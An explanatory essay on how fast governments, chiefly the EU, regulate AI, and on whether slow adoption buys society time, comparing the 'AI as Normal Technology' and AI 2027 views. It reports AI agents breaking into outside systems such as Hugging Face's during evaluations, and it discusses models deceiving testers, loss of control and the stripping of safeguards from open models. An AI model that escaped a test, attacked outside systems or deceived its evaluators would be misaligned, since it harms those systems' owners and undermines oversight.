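| EU duties on general-purpose models | ChatGPT's release | 44 months until enforceable | Documentation for all, and risk reduction for the most capable models |

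Italy's data protection authority moved quickly because it already had a privacy law to enforce. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy and brought it back about four weeks later with an age check and clearer privacy notices. Medicare's telehealth changes in 2020 were also fast because the government could suspend existing rules.

The American federal response to the 2026 hack was quick but has created no new legal duties for AI developers. In a voluntary accord on 29 September, which the Associated Press and other outlets reported, six technology companies promised internal controls and outside audits. Five days earlier, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner had introduced a much stronger bill. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that the bill would create a permanent safety board and penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. If Congress does not pass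 the bill before its term ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

California and New York passed their laws in 2025, before the hack, so they show how fast a state can legislate but not how it responds to an emergency. California's 12 months become about 23 if we count from the introduction of an earlier, stricter bill, which the legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed. The state laws took effect faster than the EU's partly because they require less. A developer can publish its own safety plan without waiting for a European standard or for 27 governments to name authorities. The penalties are also much smaller. California's law sets fines of up to $1 million per violation, while under the EU Act a provider of a general-purpose model can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

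### Enforcement by December 2026

The Commission first used its new powers in late August 2026, about three weeks after it got them. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates its first formal questions to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. The Commission sent one set to developers of advanced models, asking about security and independent testing, and the other to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. Companies can face fines for misleading answers, but these questions come before any formal case.

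In October, three months after OpenAI disclosed the first attack, the Commission also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' attacks on outside organisations during the summer. It later asked for more detail. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had happened, whether they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It received the replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, and had imposed no penalty on either company. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who expect formal proceedings in December or January.

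Such a case would test an uncertain part of the law. The Act exempts some research done before a product's release, and this exemption might apply because the models carried out the attacks during internal tests. But providers of the most capable models must manage the risks of developing them, so the Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess those risks properly.

The Commission has few people for this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the staff of its model evaluation unit at 36, though a panel of 60 independent experts supports them. In November, campaigners wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties still depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked for the capacity to check those claims. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

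## Does slow adoption give society time to respond to AI?

The EU could not enforce rules on general-purpose models until 44 months after ChatGPT's release. Whether that is slow or fast depends on whether AI does its damage within a year or two or over decades. "AI as Normal Technology" (Narayanan and Kapoor, April 2025) gives the best-known argument for the longer timescale.

They expect the largest effects to come slowly, but unlike the gradualism argument, they don't assume that legislators will keep up. They call the slow pace of regulation a problem even if AI spreads no faster than it does now.

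### The four stages

Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean that people and institutions will decide what AI does, as they did with earlier inventions. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't mean minor. The essay describes what they consider the median outcome and gives no probabilities.

They divide the path from a new AI method to its effects on society into four stages. The examples in the table come from slides by Narayanan.

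| Stage | Example | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | The cost of computing, and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Models that do well in tests but fail in use, and know-how that firms never wrote down |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | The time people need to learn what a product is good for |
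| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Firms, laws and social norms that have to change, often together |

The limit on products is the least obvious. The game-playing program AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours because losing a game against itself did no harm. Driverless cars also improve with practice, but they took two decades because a mistake on the road can kill someone. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays wherever errors have serious consequences and nobody can simulate the work accurately. As an example of misleading tests, they cite a tool that the software company Epic sold to hospitals for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it was partly detecting the doctor's diagnosis.

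Most of these limits lie outside the AI system, so Narayanan and Kapoor think a better model cannot remove them. Testing a drug on patients takes time even if an AI designed it. They therefore expect AI's effects to be gradual even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast. They also expect people to change jobs as machines take over tasks, and more and more people to supervise AI. In September 2025 they restated the thesis in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They conceded there that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds a better one.

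The essay's other main claim is that AI's benefits and risks arise mostly when people deploy it rather than when laboratories develop it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to focus on how people use AI and to build resilience, for example through early-warning systems, mandatory incident reporting and help for the people who defend computer networks. They reject nonproliferation, which tries to limit who can get powerful AI. They argue that the knowledge is already widespread, and that when a society relies on a few models, a flaw in one can affect many users, just as worms in the 2000s spread through computers that all ran Windows. They would cautiously promote competition and open models, though they admit that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

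The newsletter separates its economic argument from its safety argument, so a reader can accept one without the other. The economic argument depends mainly on slow diffusion, while the safety argument depends on whether people can control AI systems that may not share their aims.

### Will adoption stay slow?

In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told Anthropic's chief executive in early 2026 that "diffusion is cope", an excuse people make when a model can't do something. He argued that AI should be easier to hire than a person. A new employee takes months to learn how a company works, while an AI system can read all the company's messages and documents in minutes. Employers also risk hiring badly because they can't see an applicant's faults, but once they have checked one AI they can run any number of copies. Firms hire people despite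 these difficulties and pay them more than $50 trillion a year, so Patel concludes that if firms don't hire AI instead, it must be because AI can't do the work.

Patel's view comes partly from trying for years to get language models to do tasks such as choosing the best clips from a transcript. They do a "seven-out-of-ten job", and he still hires people because he can't teach a model to improve over several months as he can an employee. If most firms are in his position, adoption is slow mainly because the models aren't capable enough, and the delay could end soon after they learn to improve on the job.

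His comparison leaves out that employers already have contracts, professional licences and insurance for human workers, and that courts know how to deal with their mistakes. Copying also has a drawback, because every copy of a faulty model has the same fault. Insurers gave that reason for refusing to cover diagnoses that no doctor had reviewed. But this explains caution in hospitals much better than caution about podcast clips, so Patel is probably right about much ordinary office work.

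Amodei replied that diffusion is real and "extremely fast, but not instant". A developer can start using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, straight away. At a large company, lawyers and security staff have to approve it first, and executives have to justify the cost and plan how to introduce it to perhaps 3,000 developers. Start-ups therefore adopt it many months earlier. Amodei thinks that even after AI can match Nobel Prize winners, it could take one or two years, and conceivably five, for trillions of dollars in revenue to follow.

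Amodei has money at stake on this delay, because Anthropic has to order computing power a year or two in advance. At the start of 2026, its revenue was about $10 billion a year. If it kept growing tenfold each year, it would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027. But Amodei said that if he bought enough computing power for that and only $800 billion came in, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy, so he buys less. Because he sells AI, he has a reason to claim that customers will adopt it at once, so his decision to plan for a delay is better evidence than most of what AI companies say about adoption. Growth has fallen short of tenfold. In December, Mediasat reported that Anthropic's quarterly revenue was $17 billion, which comes to about $68 billion a year, roughly seven times the rate in January.

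The delay Amodei expects is still far shorter than the decades Narayanan and Kapoor expect. By his estimate, AI could transform the economy in about the time the EU took to make its rules for general-purpose models enforceable.

A firm that adopts slowly may also lose its customers to one built around AI from the start. This could make the habits of existing firms irrelevant, but it would take time too. New firms that start with 1 per cent of a market need almost ten years to reach 50 per cent if their share grows by half every year, and nearly six if it doubles every year. Existing firms may copy them sooner out of fear. But the badly run mills near Mumbai survived for years because competition was weak, and a new bank or hospital needs a licence. New firms can also run into limits that no firm controls. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter gives the example of legal services. If the lawyers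 on both sides use AI to write longer arguments, neither gains an advantage and a judge still has to read them all.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, helped write AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and soon far exceeds human abilities. He and his co-authors replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, arguing that the boldest adopters set the pace and that the two had looked at the most cautious ones. Hospitals may take years to approve an official tool, but in one survey 76 per cent of doctors said they used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without involving their institutions.

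The results of such surveys vary widely. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 per cent of doctors used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent a year earlier. Many of the others who used AI used it for chores such as transcribing dictated notes. Both surveys are now old, and neither shows how much doctors relied on the answers.

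Alexander and his co-authors argue more convincingly that a slow insurance company makes little difference, because the adopters that matter in their scenario are the AI laboratories, the government and the military. The laboratories have already handed most of their coding to AI. The AI Futures Project also doubts that hours of use are a good measure of importance, since an official could get the numbers for a major policy from a chatbot in a single session.

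It also disputes the speed limit on products. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so driverless cars may have needed two decades only because today's AI learns inefficiently from experience. That is a fair objection to treating the delay as permanent. But even a car that learned to drive in a day would have to cover hundreds of millions of miles to prove it was safe, so faster learning would remove only part of the delay.

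In November 2025 the two camps published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It followed a workshop where several of them spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. They agree that AI will spread fairly gradually until there is "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and cheaper. They also agree that if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, AI will not be a normal technology. The three AI 2027 signatories gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for its arrival. Narayanan and Kapoor think no laboratory can build it without long experience of the real world.

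The first step of the gradualism argument holds for AI that people have to supervise, but both camps expect it to fail if AI can replace people at almost everything.

Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, object to writers who treat AGI as a solvent that will dissolve institutions and leave only progress. They place AI alongside markets and bureaucracies, which also organise what large numbers of people know. This is a useful criticism of *AI 2027*, which expects superintelligence to help the laboratories get bureaucracies to cut red tape. Telling a ministry which rule to drop doesn't make officials, courts and voters agree to drop it. Still, institutions can change quickly under pressure, as Medicare did within weeks in 2020, so the criticism is a reason to expect resistance but doesn't establish how long it would last.

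For now, adopting AI across the economy will probably take years. The expectation that it will take decades relies heavily on earlier technologies, none of which could do any of the work needed to put it into use.

### Which harms wait for wide use

The second step of the argument, that effects arrive with use, is true of only some harms. Whether it is true of a particular harm depends on how many people have to use AI before that harm can happen.

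| Harm | Who has to use AI first | Does it wait for wide adoption? |
|---|---|---|
| Job loss | Many employers or their customers | Mostly |
| Misuse | One attacker | No |
| Accidents | The people or organisations that rely on the system | Partly |
| Loss of control | The developer | No |

Job loss fits the gradualist's claim best. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) accepts this part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case, noting that three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, American economic growth was average, unemployment was under 5 per cent and radiologists' pay was still rising. National averages can hide sudden losses, as they did when cities replaced their telephone operators, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves mention substantial job losses among copywriters and translators. Translators can lose work even if no translation agency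 adopts AI, because clients can use a chatbot instead. Even so, millions of jobs can't disappear until a great many people have changed how they get work done.

Thompson disagrees with Kapoor and Narayanan about misuse. He fears that AI will keep developing dangerous abilities that its makers didn't foresee, and concludes that it is abnormal enough to justify extraordinary rules on what companies may sell. They answered him in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, where they write that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption".

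This is a large concession for the gradualism argument, though it doesn't contradict their original essay, in which they said that risks arise at deployment. Only diffusion is slow, and a criminal can use AI without waiting for it. Their case on misuse must therefore depend on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI.

They give reasons to think defenders can win. Programs that search software for weaknesses have outperformed people for years. Anyone can download them, but they became mainly defensive tools because software makers could run them on their own products first. A persuasive email can be used for advertising or fraud, and the model writing it has no information about which, so filters in the email system are a better defence than restrictions on the model. Someone who wants to build a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and governments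 can make all of these harder to get.

But they admit that the early internet was unsafe while defenders caught up. For a time, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies to be at real risk from AI.

Those organisations also adopt new technology slowly. To defend itself with AI, a hospital has to find the money, get approval, train its staff and change its procedures, while the attacker needs only a working model. Slow adoption therefore makes misuse more dangerous, even if it reassures gradualists about jobs, because it delays the defence and not the attack. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to recognise this, since they want governments to encourage defenders to adopt AI.

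Accidents are a mixed case. They generally increase with use, and people usually test a system on small tasks before trusting it with large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it stole them or ignored traffic laws, its owner would switch it off long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. They also argue that careless firms lose business. Uber had to sell its driverless-car unit and Cruise is gone, while the more cautious Waymo leads the market.

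That correction works when people can see who caused the harm. A car crash happens at a known time and place, and the car has a known manufacturer. The harms of social media are much harder to trace, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that regulators have been slow to act on them. A single update can also reach everyone at once. For about 24 hours in May 2025, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok gave strange answers to most questions, and Prospect cites the episode to argue that AI doesn't fail in the understandable ways that the word "normal" suggests. Grok did little lasting damage that day, but people had taken years to come to rely on chatbots and the fault reached them all within hours, so accidents can be sudden even when the adoption that makes them possible is slow.

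Loss of control may not require any outside users. In the AI 2027 scenario, a laboratory uses its own models to build better ones and loses control of them before most of the world has access. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI acts against its developer's intentions on a huge scale, a "speculative" risk. They mean that more research could show the true risk to be zero, as later measurements did for an asteroid that in early 2025 seemed to have a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth. They regard an AI's deception of its testers as an engineering problem, and expect better AI to make it easier to detect.

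Even if we don't know whether a catastrophe will happen, we have reason to prepare, especially if we might find out too late. Their argument also assumes that testing happens before an AI can do harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation, causing harm before they were in wide use. This was far from a catastrophe, but it shows that developers can't count on a test to contain the system they are testing.

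The joint statement addresses this danger. Both camps want people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and they agree that rapid, secret improvement inside a laboratory would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic. Neither camp relies on slow adoption to protect against that.

### Adaptation buffers and the open-weight lag

The time society has to prepare for misuse of AI starts when the first model gains a dangerous ability and ends when almost anyone can get it. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, named this interval an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025). The first developers to reach a new level of ability spend a great deal, and others then reach it more cheaply. Toner thinks governments can't stop this spread for long but can see it coming and use the interval to strengthen defences. They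 might, for example, improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA or fix weaknesses in important software.

How long the buffer lasts depends largely on open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy and remove its safeguards. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, using an index that combines many tests, it put the average lag since 2023 at about three months. In a 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan likewise put the gap between the frontier and what the public can get at "at most a few months".

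Let L be this lag, R the time a government needs to respond, and W any warning it gets before the first model has the dangerous ability, all in months. The measure is late by

R − (L + W)

The table applies this to the response times of some earlier measures, assuming no warning.

| Measure | Response time | If open models lag by 3 months | If they lag by 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's order against ChatGPT | 4 months | 1 month late | 8 months early |
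| EU ban on sexual deepfake tools | 10 months | 7 months late | 2 months early |
| California's law on frontier AI | 12 months | 9 months late | On time |
| New York's RAISE Act | 22 months | 19 months late | 10 months late |
| EU duties on general-purpose models | 44 months | 41 months late | 32 months late |

With a lag of three months, even the Italian order, which relied on an existing law, would come too late. Delay also matters more for open models than for most products, because a government can't recall a model that thousands of people have already copied. By comparison, it can still compensate workers a year after they lose their jobs.

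The comparison is rough. Developers may tune open models to do well on tests, in which case the lag in practical ability is longer than three months. The lag for a particular ability, such as finding flaws in software, may also differ from the average. But an attacker might steal a closed model or trick it into helping, and then the buffer is close to zero.

The easiest way to give society more time to respond is to get earlier warning. If the lag is three months, a government needs nine months' notice to pass a law that takes a year. It can get some of this warning by following trends in what models can do, and some from developers, who see a new model's abilities before the public does. Both camps want developers to report such results quickly. Kapoor and Narayanan are also fairly comfortable with outsiders evaluating models before release, because this can give defenders a head start.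 In practice, they may disagree with Thompson less than the words "normal" and "abnormal" suggest.

Kapoor and Narayanan object much more strongly to bans and licences. The treaties against nuclear weapons worked partly because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, and AI has no such bottleneck. To keep dangerous abilities rare, governments would have to restrict open models, then access to closed ones, and perhaps even the movement of researchers. The US government tried similar controls on encryption software in the 1990s but eventually gave up, and online banking now depends on encryption. But a few months' delay is more useful than Kapoor and Narayanan suggest if defenders use it well, since the same few months make up most of the buffer.

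A delay helps only if someone acts during it. Software companies can repair a flaw in days or weeks, but resilience also needs legislatures to provide money, agencies to work together, and thousands of hospitals and schools to install the repairs. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government is bad at this. They blame procedures added over decades and the many officials and bodies that can block a decision, and they note that the government had still not acted even on measures that both camps support. This is the weakest part of their case, because they recommend resilience on the grounds that AI spreads too easily to be contained, yet resilience depends on the slowest institutions, the kind that also delayed the AI Act.

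A reviewer in Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't apply to laws on present harms such as deepfakes, because legislators don't need to wait for evidence before passing them.

### A quiet period followed by a surge

Slow adoption gives governments more time to respond to harms that depend on adoption, such as job losses, but they may not use it. While little seems to be happening, voters have other worries, and people who warned of disruption look foolish. Narayanan and Kapoor noticed something similar after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Many people were disappointed with the model and became more interested in the normal-technology thesis, although the thesis is not about whether AI abilities are levelling off. If one product launch can change expectations that much, ten uneventful years could change them far more.

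Waiting to respond is dangerous because adoption follows an S-curve, slow at first and then fast. Suppose a government ignores a technology until it reaches 10 per cent of its ceiling, then needs 44 months to put a law into force. By then the technology will be at 82 per cent of its ceiling if it spreads as fast as hybrid corn did in Iowa, or 42 per cent if it spreads as fast as hybrid corn did in Alabama. In Iowa, it took about 17 years from the invention to reach 10 per cent, but those years don't help a government that waits through them. If the same government starts when the technology is at 1 per cent, the law takes effect at about 30 per cent even at Iowa's speed. A technology's effects can also lag behind its use and then arrive all at once, as the productivity gains from electric motors did in the 1920s.

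Governments can start preparing before the public is paying attention. The European Commission proposed the AI Act well before ChatGPT, when few voters cared about AI, though it prepared for the wrong kind of system. The blogger oliviahelens argues in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that a change can be slow and still be unlike any earlier one. In that case, extra years help only if governments use some of them to prepare for possibilities that have no precedent in past technologies.

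A government can guard against complacency by deciding in advance what would make it act. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report for which language models wrote most of the first draft, recommends different triggers for different kinds of harm. It suggests that help for workers can follow observed changes in the labour market, while security measures should follow what AI can do, even before it is widely used. This fits the distinction between harms that depend on adoption and harms that don't, although job figures can still give too little notice if losses come in a surge.

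One of their proposed triggers is AI that can independently finish software projects lasting several weeks. Another is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. By Anthropic's own estimate, Claude led about half that share of the company's research in August 2026, although "leading" work under supervision may not count as automating it. Nearly all of the rise came within six months, so a government that checked once a year could miss most of it. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if AI becomes transformative in the late 2020s.
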